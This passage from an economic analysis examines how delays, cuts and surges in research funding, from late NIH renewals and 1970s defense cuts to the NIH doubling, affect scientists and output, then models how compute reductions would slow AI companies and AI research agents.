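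Late renewals increased the number of people with no job in the United States, an effect that appeared in the year the grant expired and lasted at least five years. They also reduced the chance of working at an American university by about 5 percentage points at first, but that gap closed within two years as people in the other laboratories left too. Most of the people who left universities early would have left anyway.

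About half of that group did not appear in the 2020 census, which suggests they had left the country for good. Among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the share was about 70%. People born in the United States were more likely than immigrants to stop working, but nearly all the immigrants who stopped had left the country. Universities have access to visas that private employers don't, so immigrants may have had more reason to keep a university job.

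Tham and colleagues also report that people who stopped working in the US were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. This overstates what they measured. Of the 3 extra people in every 100 who stopped working in the US, 2.6 had no paper in a typical year afterward and 0.4 had at least one. So 87% of the extra leavers did not publish in a typical year, but some technicians and students would not have published that year even if they had stayed. The evidence of lost research is stronger for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, because papers are central to their careers and 96% of the extra departures among them came with no publications.

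The 20% fall in earnings is also less certain than the effect on employment. It was measured only among people with American earnings in every year, and the late renewal affected who was in that group. People who kept working were more likely to start a job at a new university and no more likely to start one in industry, so they don't seem to have given up research for better-paid work.

### Why a second grant protects a laboratory

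A year before its grant expired, the median laboratory with one R01 spent $13,900 a month on pay and $900 on suppliers, so its head could not save much without cutting pay. In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham found that laboratories with late renewals cut their spending by 50% over the period from three months before the delay to a year after it, and by more than 90% in the worst month.

A second R01 can cover these salaries until the first one resumes. Faculty were safe because many have permanent contracts that the university supports. The people most at risk had temporary jobs that depended on a single grant.

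Universities sometimes lend laboratories money to cover a funding gap, but the six laboratory heads Tham and colleagues interviewed expected such help to be too small to save jobs. A grants administrator said universities were more willing to pay for one-time purchases such as equipment than for salaries.

Staff also have to decide what to do before anyone knows when the money will come. One university's union contract required laboratory heads to warn employees six months ahead if funding was not secure. Another laboratory lost a technician who had taken a new job before the renewal arrived. Such early decisions would explain why delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. The estimated rise in the chance of not working was smaller after long delays (1.1 percentage points) than after shorter ones (4.5), though the difference could be due to chance.

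Uncertainty probably drives some people out of laboratories whose money arrives on time. The comparison can't capture these departures, so it is likely to understate the harm from unreliable funding. It also leaves out laboratories that lost their grants altogether.

A short funding gap can damage a laboratory even after the money returns, because the people who leave would have produced the results that support the next application. One laboratory head warned that after falling behind, "you don't have people and can't produce data". But Tham and colleagues measured careers, not laboratory output, so they can't say how many papers were lost this way. Babina and colleagues found that faculty accounted for the papers lost when federal funding fell at 22 universities. Any loss of papers from trainees giving up science would mostly show up years later, when some of them would have been running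 laboratories.

Late renewals account for only about 5% of the people in the sample who were not working in the US five years later, because four-fifths of renewals came on time. Tham and colleagues expect larger disruptions to do more damage. They also warn that if grants are spread across more laboratories, as some reformers want, fewer laboratories will hold two grants and more will have to let people go when a renewal is late.

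### The fall in US military funding in the 1970s

In the 1970s the US Department of Defense made a much larger and longer cut than a late renewal, which affects a few laboratories for a few months. After the Second World War the department had become one of the biggest funders of American university research, and the most important one in engineering and the physical sciences. Students protesting against the Vietnam War attacked universities' links with the military, and political pressure pushed the department to withdraw. Its funding fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered.

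In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found that the numbers of university scientists and new PhDs fell over the following decades, as did the amount of research. Early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry.

Some scientists who lost military funding became more likely to patent. In the technology areas most exposed to the cut, defense patents that drew on science increased at first and then declined for a long time. Fewer PhDs entered the defense industry, and the American lead shrank in fields that the military had once driven.

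A plausible explanation for the rise and fall is that scientists who moved to companies brought existing ideas with them, while universities produced fewer new ideas and fewer new scientists to follow them. Babina and colleagues found that a cut in federal funding roughly doubled a researcher's chance of appearing on a patent, but they studied too short a period to show whether the increase would last. The experience of the 1970s suggests that it might not.

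The effects of training fewer people take a long time to appear. In a field of steady size, the number of scientists equals the number who enter each year multiplied by the average length of a career. If careers last 30 years and the number of entrants falls by 30%, the field shrinks by about 1% of its original size each year and takes 30 years to shrink by the full 30%.

Fall in the number of scientists = 30% × (years since the cut / 30)

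The field is 5% smaller after five years and 30% smaller after 30. If recruitment returns to normal after five years, the field stays 5% smaller for another 25, until the missing scientists would have begun to retire. Closing the gap sooner would require recruiting more people than before the cut. The calculation assumes that nobody already in the field leaves before retirement, so the real decline after 1970 would have been faster at first.

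Other changes in the same years make it harder to say how much of the decline was due to the military cut. The Nixon administration also cut civilian science budgets, and physics entered a 15-year slump that drove out many young scientists, according to Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026). If scientists without military funding were losing money too, comparing them with those who had it would understate the effect of the military cut. The protests could make the comparison overstate the effect, because they may have put students off the subjects the Department of Defense funded.

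### The 2025 grant terminations

Between late February and late August 2025, the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants worth $5.08 billion in total. Researchers had spent about 52% of that money, and the NIH withdrew the remaining $2.45 billion. These figures come from public records analyzed in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

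Harvard held 637 of the grants and lost roughly $1.3 billion, more than half of all the money withdrawn. The University of California system held 485 and lost about $0.5 billion. The loss for each career stage is the value of that group's grants multiplied by the share that the NIH canceled.

| Holder of the grant | Grants terminated | Money withdrawn (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 1,044 | $1,720 million |
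| Associate professors | 366 | $299 million |
| Assistant professors | 251 | $94 million |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 100 | $7 million |
| Doctoral students | 279 | $6 million |
| Others | 251 | $333 million |

Early-career researchers, in the third to fifth rows, held 27% of the terminated grants but lost only about 4% of the money. That 4% leaves out cuts to professors' grants, which often pay the salaries of students and postdoctoral researchers. The NIH also withdrew about $222 million from 101 training grants to institutions, 16 times what it withdrew from doctoral students' and postdoctoral researchers' own grants. The late renewals that Tham and colleagues studied also hurt trainees, even though faculty held the grants.

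Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations fell disproportionately on women and early-career researchers, but they don't compare the terminated grants with those that survived. Their tables show that women had spent 57.9% of their grant money when their grants ended and men had spent 48.2%, so women lost 42.1% of the value of their grants and men lost 51.8%. The text mislabels the spent shares as unspent and so wrongly reports that women had more money left.

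*Effect of the 2025 National Institutes of Health grants disruption* provides the missing comparison by career stage. It covers 80,976 active awards, of which 4,961 were terminated or frozen. People holding their first NIH grant were 77% more likely to have it disrupted than other holders of similar grants. In a stricter test that measured everyone's status in the same year, the difference fell to 22%, and that remaining difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the terminations affected newcomers more is therefore suggestive at best.

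Nobody can yet tell from these records how much research the terminations prevented. Papers from a laboratory's earlier work continue to appear for years, and Oliveira and colleagues have no comparison group to show what the terminated projects would have produced. They estimate $6.29 billion in lost economic output by assuming that each dollar of NIH money generates $2.56 of activity. That multiplier describes the average dollar, and they present the result as a benchmark, not a measured loss.

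Many grants have since resumed, but about $1.4 billion worth remained frozen or canceled at the start of 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Tham and colleagues' results suggest that restoring the money doesn't fully undo the damage, because some staff will have left. One 60-year-old laboratory head at Harvard, whose team had left, told Michigan Public that the loss had set the laboratory back a decade and was "probably not recoverable" at that career stage (*Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science*, 2026). A hiring freeze also made it unlikely that a younger scientist would take over.

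There are early signs that more researchers will leave. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs soon after the cuts began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had felt that way six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. These figures probably overstate departures, because people may misremember how they felt before a crisis and many who consider leaving never do.

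The NIH also made about 3,500 fewer grants in 2025 than its yearly average over the previous decade, partly because of a new policy of paying for several years of a grant at once. Its total spending had largely caught up by the end of the year, but a budget that looks stable can still leave more laboratories without a current grant. The number of NIH-funded lead investigators fell in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* (2026).

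One study of the 2025 changes does estimate a causal effect, though in economics, not medicine. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, examined 28,081 working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. They compared universities that relied heavily on federal research money with other American universities and with British ones, before and after federal agencies began screening grants for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis".

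Researchers at the more dependent universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use these words when writing about gender, race or the environment. The drop also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests that economists were censoring themselves. About half of the drop came from papers whose main research question concerned these subjects, so researchers changed more than their wording.

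Rohner and colleagues found no fall in paper counts that was specific to the dependent universities. American output fell relative to British output, but the estimate is too imprecise to be informative. Economists can often keep working with a computer and existing data, so the lack of a clear drop is weak evidence about laboratories that pay for staff, animals and equipment from grants.

### AI staff and AI agents after a compute reduction

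An AI company pays for wages and compute separately, while a laboratory with one grant may pay for nearly everything from it. If a treaty or an export ban took away a company's chips but not its money, the company could keep its researchers and might even have more to spend on them. A company that lost its investors would have to cut both wages and compute, much more like a laboratory waiting for its grant to be renewed.

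Researchers might still leave a company where they could no longer test their ideas. The effect on overall AI progress would then depend on whether other companies or countries had more compute to offer. Suppose two companies have equal staff and compute, research output follows Tadepalli's equation, and the first company then loses nine-tenths of its compute.

| | Output of the first company | Output of the second company | Combined output |
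|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reduction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After it, if nobody moves | 35% | 100% | 68% |
| After it, if half the first company's staff join the second | 24% | 125% | 75% |

Staff who move elsewhere after a cut reduce the total loss of research output but increase the loss at the company they leave. The same would apply if researchers moved abroad because their country restricted its developers and others did not. Departing researchers would also take what they had learned about which methods work, as scientists who lost military funding in the 1970s probably took ideas to industry.

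If the reduction applied to every developer, researchers wouldn't get more compute by moving to a competitor. Some would probably leave for other kinds of work, and a long reduction could discourage students from entering the field. Going by the career arithmetic above, the effect on students would be slow. These are guesses about how people would behave.

The effect of a compute cut is easier to predict for AI agents than for human researchers, because agents can't work without compute. Suppose agents do a share s of a company's research labor, and a tenfold cut in compute reduces the agents and the experiments equally.

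Remaining labor = (1 − s) + 0.1 × s

Remaining output = (remaining labor)^0.55 × 0.1^0.45

| Agents' share of research labor before the reduction | Labor left | Output left | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 35% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 55% | 26% | 3.9 |
| 90% | 19% | 14% | 7.0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10 |

The more a company has automated its research, the more a cut in compute is also a loss of research labor. The calculation is simplified because it treats an agent's work as a perfect substitute for a person's. The company could also keep more of its agents running by doing fewer experiments, but it might not be able to keep them all. If it had used 12% of its R&D compute for AI-driven research before the cut, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026, keeping every agent running would take more than the 10% it had left. Switching to smaller models that need less compute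 would help, but would probably lower the quality of the work.

Agents could also resume work as soon as the company had chips again, with no need to recruit or train them. So the lasting loss from a brief cut would come mainly from human researchers who had left in the meantime.

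## Sudden increases, delays and recovery

Much of the evidence on research money comes from budget increases, including the NIH's 2009 stimulus projects and the extra funding used to estimate 2.3 patents per $10 million. Using these results to predict the effect of a cut assumes that cuts have the opposite effect of increases. This may not hold, because a funder can end a grant in a day, but training the people who would use a new one takes years. Between 1998 and 2007, the NIH budget rose very quickly and then declined slowly.

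### The doubling of the NIH budget

In 1998 a group from both parties in Congress wanted to double the NIH's budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration decided to do it in five. Spending rose from about $14 billion a year to $27 billion in 2003. After consumer price inflation the increase was 76%, compared with 40% over the whole of the previous decade, according to Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*

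Then growth almost stopped. The budget rose by 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007, so inflation reduced its real value by 6.6% between those years. The fall was 10.9% when measured with a price index for biomedical research, which rises faster than consumer prices.

The table combines Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for new and previously funded applicants. It covers the R01 and equivalent grants.

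| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Grants awarded | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, all applications | 31% | 30% | 21% |
| Success rate, applicants new to NIH funding | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35% | 35% | 24% |

In 2006 the NIH awarded fewer of these grants than in 1998, even though its budget was about twice as large in dollars. One reason is that the average new award rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006.

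Another reason is that each grant commits money for several years. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on four-year grants, so that $25 million becomes free each year for new ones. If its budget rises to $120 million and stays there, it can start grants worth $45 million a year in the first year, but in each of the next three years it has only $25 million for new grants, the same as before the increase. A budget that stops growing can therefore feel like a steep cut to people who apply in the years just after. An agency would normally spread the new money out more evenly, but the NIH had little time to do so.

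Applications kept rising while the number of awards fell. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the success rate in 2006 would have been about 25%, so their growth explains roughly two-fifths of the drop. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute this growth to researchers who apply repeatedly because they fear losing their laboratories. The average number of submissions per new award rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2007, and the share of winners who succeeded on their first attempt fell from 51% to 28%. Each resubmission could delay a project by perhaps a year.

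Their appendix suggests that competition from other applicants also increased. The number of people who applied in a given year rose by about 15% between 2003 and 2006. Some were reapplying after an earlier failure, and others were probably scientists whom universities had hired while money was plentiful. Either way, researchers spent more time writing and reviewing proposals just as research funding was shrinking.

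The National Science Foundation had a similar experience, though its budget did not double. It raised its average award by 72% between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists could spend less time on proposals. Applications grew by 58% while the number of awards grew by only 13%, so the success rate fell from 30% to 21%.

### Who gained, and whether output rose

During the doubling, the number of postdoctoral researchers rose quickly while the number of principal investigators, the scientists who lead grants, barely changed. Much of the increase came from people born abroad, about half of whom had trained abroad. When growth stopped, more postdocs were competing for about the same number of senior posts. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of the larger group in the 2000s to find posts in academic research.

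Grant holders were also getting older. The average age of scientists receiving their first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, and the share of grants held by scientists aged 35 or under fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. This trend began long before the doubling, and Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for it, but they note that the NIH did not use the new money to reverse it.

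Clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output is hard to find. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the money for basic research but did not produce a larger share of American scientific papers. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Freeman and Van Reenen wrote that the doubling produced no "dramatic outpouring of high-quality research" and made some problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

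This is weak evidence that the money was wasted. Nobody knows how many papers American biologists would have published without it, and publication counts miss improvements in quality. Other countries were also expanding their research, so a constant American share of the literature could hide an increase in American output. The figures do rule out an increase in papers close to the 76% increase in real spending.

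### Why fast money buys less research

Goolsbee argues that some public research money goes into higher pay, an effect that matters most when budgets rise quickly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), he found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, particularly physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely connected to defense. He concluded that conventional estimates of what the spending achieves may be 30–50% too high.

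Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, did not get the raises, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on a plan for more federal research funding. This makes it more likely that federal money caused the raises. Companies that receive no federal money also have to match the higher pay to keep their engineers, so some of the research that the government buys replaces research that companies would have done.

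The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage increase in the number of scientists when pay rises by 1%. If all the money goes on pay, then:

Number of scientists = constant × (spending)^(ε / (1 + ε))

If the elasticity of labor supply, ε, is 0.5, a 50% increase in spending raises the number of scientists by only 14% and their pay by 31%. If ε is 2, which is more plausible once students have had time to train, the same increase raises the number of scientists by 31% and their pay by 14%.

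The NIH doubling seems to have raised prices less than this argument predicts. The budget rose 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and 66% after adjusting for biomedical research prices, so research became only about 6% more expensive relative to other goods. One possible reason is that the NIH could recruit young biologists from abroad, while a defense program that needed US citizens had a much smaller pool.

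The shortage of investigators was more severe when the NIH was young. Its budget doubled four times between 1948 and 1960, from $25 million to about $400 million. Stephan (2015), in *The Endless Frontier*, quotes a 1960 history in which a shortage of qualified investigators was "a continuing bottleneck" from the beginning. The agency responded by paying to train doctoral students and postdocs, which could add investigators only years later.

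Pay could also make a cut do more harm than the matching increase did good. Suppose spending rises by 50%, pay rises by 31% as in the first example, and the funder then withdraws all the extra money. Employers are usually reluctant to reduce pay. If they keep it at the new level, the original budget pays for only 76% of the original number of scientists, so the temporary increase leaves a smaller workforce than before. Over time, inflation and new contracts would bring pay down again and restore some of the posts.

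Expansion itself has costs too. Universities have to build laboratories, hire and train staff, and disrupt existing work. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that these costs rise more than in proportion to the speed of the change. Their model tracks the number of active scientists:

Scientists this year = new entrants + (1 − δ) × scientists last year

A share δ of scientists leaves research each year. If a field has 100 scientists and δ is 5%, it needs five entrants a year to stay the same size. To grow to 120 in one year it needs 25 entrants, but after that it needs only six a year, so most of the new training places are no longer needed. If it instead grows by two scientists a year for ten years, it needs seven or eight entrants a year, and the extra training places are much easier to wind down.

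If disruption is proportional to the square of each year's growth, the one-year expansion causes 400 units of disruption (20²) and the ten-year expansion causes 40 (10 × 2²). But the ten-year expansion also gives up 90 scientist-years of research. Gradual growth is therefore better only if the reduction in disruption outweighs the lost research, and Freeman and Van Reenen did not estimate the size of the disruption for the NIH. They recommend deciding how large the research system should be and moving toward that size smoothly. They also suggest that universities put part of each grant into a fund that could support researchers when budgets level off.

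### From a vote in Congress to higher productivity

Even well-spent money takes a long time to show results. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, measured the delay for the whole US economy. They identified 257 large changes in the research funding Congress approved for five agencies from 1947 to 2019, then read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reasons for each. They dropped 46 changes that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as stimulus packages, because a recession could affect both the budget and later productivity.

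The table shows what followed an unexpected increase in nondefense research funding. The changes are for an increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research capital by 1% at its peak.

| Outcome | Time after the vote | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Government research spending | Little change for 18 months, peak after about 6 years | – |
| Number of researchers | Higher from about year 3 to year 8 | Up to 0.5% |
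| New PhDs in science and engineering | Higher from year 7 or 8, peak around year 10 | More than 1% |
| Patents, weighted by their value to investors | Higher from year 7 to year 13 | Up to 2% |
| Productivity of American business | Flat for several years, then a slow rise to year 15 | About 0.2% |

Defense research had no reliable long-run effect on productivity, meaning the output businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital. This may be because so much defense research is secret.

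The estimated returns are very high. Part of the 0.2% came from roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time. Allowing for these, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% larger stock of government research capital raises productivity by about 0.11%. That stock is worth about 6% of a year's GDP, so an extra dollar of it adds about $1.80 to GDP each year (0.11/0.06). Their more reliable estimates give a return of 140–210% a year, before subtracting the 16% of the stock that becomes obsolete annually.

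These numbers can't be compared directly with elasticities of papers or citations because they measure how public research affects the whole economy, including companies that build on it. Their precision also depends heavily on the space race. Without the late 1950s and early 1960s, the result is only marginally significant.

The main limitation for studying cuts is that about two-thirds of the 257 changes were increases, and the method assumes that a cut has the same effect as an equal increase, in reverse. It therefore can't show whether cuts act faster or have larger effects than increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that slower growth in government research explains a fifth to a quarter of the slowdown in American productivity growth after the 1960s. They apply the estimated elasticity to the slowdown in spending, so their figure depends on the same assumption.

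Part of the long delay is administrative. Agencies need time to invite applications, choose among them and pay out the money. A cut requires little of this work, so inputs can fall much faster than they rise. The NIH terminated grants within months in 2025, and Tham found similarly fast falls in spending when renewals came late.

How soon a cut reduces the number of papers depends on whether the funder lets existing projects finish. Suppose every project takes three years and a funder halves the number of new projects but lets existing ones finish. The number of papers stays the same for three years and then halves. If the funder also stops half of the existing projects, the number of papers falls in the first year. An evaluation two years after the cut would find no loss in the first case and a loss of half in the second, although both funders end up supporting the same amount of research.

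Productivity responds slowly enough to mislead governments about the effects of a cut. If a cut to nondefense research had the opposite effects to those in the table, a government that checked after five years would see fewer researchers but almost no change in productivity, and most of the economic loss would come under later governments.

### The price of changing direction

Moving research money from one topic to another should do little harm if scientists can easily change topics to follow it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the NIH's requests for applications to estimate how hard it is for them to switch. In these requests, the agency invites scientists to compete for money set aside for a topic it has chosen.

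Scientists responded much more to how close a topic was to their earlier work than to how much money was offered. Being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times as large an effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Myers's working paper estimates how much money it takes to overcome this reluctance. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), persuading a scientist to move by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a qualitatively small change, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply that the scientist starts with about $330,000 a year, close to the size of an average NIH grant at the time of the doubling.

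A government that cuts one field and expands another by the same amount should expect to lose research output at first, because scientists in the first field mostly stay and look for other money, while the second grows mainly through its own members and newcomers. Even newcomers are at a disadvantage when they switch fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, a 2026 study of PhD applications to one large American university, found that applicants from another discipline were 1.3 percentage points less likely to win a place than others with similar grades and test scores.

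Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted requests were more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. Sampat notes that the projects' advantage disappears after controlling for the scientist and the field, so the projects themselves were not better.

Myers's price applies to scientists who could have continued their existing work. Someone who has just lost a grant gives up less by changing topic, so a deep cut should make scientists more willing to change, as fires did for the heads of older laboratories. But the scientists whose laboratories burned had insurance money or other help to start again, while a scientist who has lost a grant may be willing to change topic but unable to pay for it.

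### A formula for gradual adjustment

A simple equation can describe how output moves from its old level to a new one:

Y(t) = Y* + (Y0 − Y*) × e^(−λt)

Y0 is output before the change, Y* is the level where it eventually settles, t is the number of years since the change, and λ is the speed of adjustment. At λ = 0.3, output covers half of the remaining distance to Y* about every 2.3 years.

Suppose a research organization loses half of an input whose long-run elasticity is 0.6, close to the estimate for supercomputer time. Its output eventually settles at 66% of the old level (0.5^0.6). The value of λ is made up for this example. The last column shows the elasticity an economist would calculate from output at that point.

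| Years after the cut | Output | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 68% | 0.56 |
| Long run | 66% | 0.60 |

A study that stopped after one year would find that the input hardly mattered. Studies of increases have the same problem, so some of the low elasticities in research on grants may come from measuring output too early.

According to the equation, if the input returns after five years, output climbs from 74% back toward 100%. At the same speed, it reaches 80% one year after the input returns and 94% after five years.

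Over the whole episode the organization loses 1.7 years' worth of its normal output, and slightly more than half of that loss comes after the input has returned. The total is the long-run loss of 34% multiplied by the five years of the cut, whatever the value of λ. Slow adjustment delays the loss but doesn't reduce it, as long as output recovers at the same speed as it fell.

Recovery is probably slower than decline when it depends on people, because a laboratory can dismiss a postdoc in weeks but may need a year or more to recruit and train another. If λ is 0.3 during the decline but 0.15 during recovery, the total loss rises to 2.6 years of output. Recovery could be quicker where it depends on restored compute.

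The formula is too simple in two ways. It makes output fall fastest in the first year, but papers from work already under way can keep output steady for several years. Adding a delay before the decline fixes this. More seriously, output in the formula always returns to its old level once the input does, so the formula cannot represent permanent losses.

Such losses are common after cuts, and the military cuts of the 1970s reduced the number of new scientists for decades.

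A lower final level of output can represent a permanent loss. If the five-year cut in the example leaves output permanently 5% below its old path, another 1.7 years' worth of output is lost over the following 34 years. A small permanent loss can therefore eventually do as much damage as the cut itself, but a 5% difference is much harder to detect in publication data than a sudden fall.

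## How AI research depends on compute

Cutting an AI company's compute would slow it by shrinking the training runs that produce new models and by reducing the number of experiments researchers can run to learn how to train models more efficiently. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, reflects both losses.

Suppose that each year training compute triples and software efficiency rises sixfold, so effective compute grows 18-fold. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so software accounts for 62% of the growth in capability (ln 6 / ln 18). If training compute stopped growing while software kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 62% of its previous speed. But software would probably improve more slowly if researchers also lost compute for their experiments.

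The balance between compute and algorithms as sources of AI progress seems to have shifted. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024, found that growth in compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, but also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

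### How fast software efficiency is rising

Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they estimate it from how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. This requires a measure of capability that stays useful for years, but most tests become too easy within months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They fitted this equation to 1,324 test results:

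Expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Because many models took overlapping sets of tests, the equation can put two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. On this scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

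Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a main estimate that software efficiency rises about sixfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold across model families. Two other methods gave tenfold and twentyfold. Other studies listed in the essay put the gain at 3 to 16 times a year.

The estimates vary so much partly because training compute is known for only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a similarly capable model, and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, it would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Some studies also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one widely used estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high.

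Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, but only at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in every combination. With a budget of 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

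*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical forum post revised in February 2026, arrives at almost the same rate with a rough calculation. Matching OpenAI's GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips and 8 to better data. The last three factors multiply to 100 over seven years, an improvement of 1.9 times a year.

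Both figures are far below sixfold. They describe small models on fairly easy tests, so they exclude any method that helps only large models. Patel and Han also left out the training that follows pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Progress in reinforcement learning since 2024 could explain much of the gap, but this can't be checked because too few companies publish how much compute they use for it.

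Losing compute would hurt even if data is the main source of gains, because companies often improve their data by having a strong model generate examples or teach a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A company that lost most of its chips could generate fewer examples and would struggle to train better teachers.

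### Capability without larger training runs

Kaplan supported the claim about algorithmic progress by noting that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). This surprised many outsiders. California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold in their laws on advanced AI.

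Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the article. Developers still need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So a limit on the size of single runs might slow a company only a little, while a limit on its total compute would also slow its search for better algorithms.

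Software progress has also depended on compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. If its R&D compute grew at the same rate, research would speed up by about 87% a year even if the company hired nobody, according to Tadepalli's equation, which has an exponent of 0.45 on compute (4^0.45 = 1.87).

Anthropic had a reason to publicize the low figures. It has argued since June 2026 that the legal threshold should fall to 10^25 operations, and its models' small runs support that argument. The disclosure could also change outside estimates of yearly software gains. Those estimates are unaffected if outsiders overestimated the compute of old and new Claude models by the same factor, but if they overestimated the newest models by more, software has improved faster than they thought.

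OpenAI's models are an example of capability rising without better pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
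| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of that difference. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores below o1 and o3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed quality of pretraining rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, freezing pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

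Pretraining has recently improved much faster than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to loss figures that OpenAI had published, measured on OpenAI's own code. A logarithmic measure of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much.

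A sudden improvement like this could mean that AI has made OpenAI's researchers much more productive. A pseudonymous forum user suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had instead failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. Early university computers had a similar effect on fields with a backlog of calculations that nobody could do by hand. If this explanation is right, the period before 2026 shows that ideas can accumulate while a company can't use them at full scale, and that the company can recover much of the lost progress quickly afterward.

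### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

The effect of a compute cut on software progress depends on whether researchers can get by with fewer experiments. They might design each one more carefully, test more ideas in small models, or discard weak ideas before running anything. The elasticity of substitution measures how well such efforts can make up for the lost compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe software progress with an equation:

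Yearly increase in software efficiency = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the current level of software efficiency, F is research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. A λ below 1 means that doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Research effort combines experiment compute (K) and labor (L):

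F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

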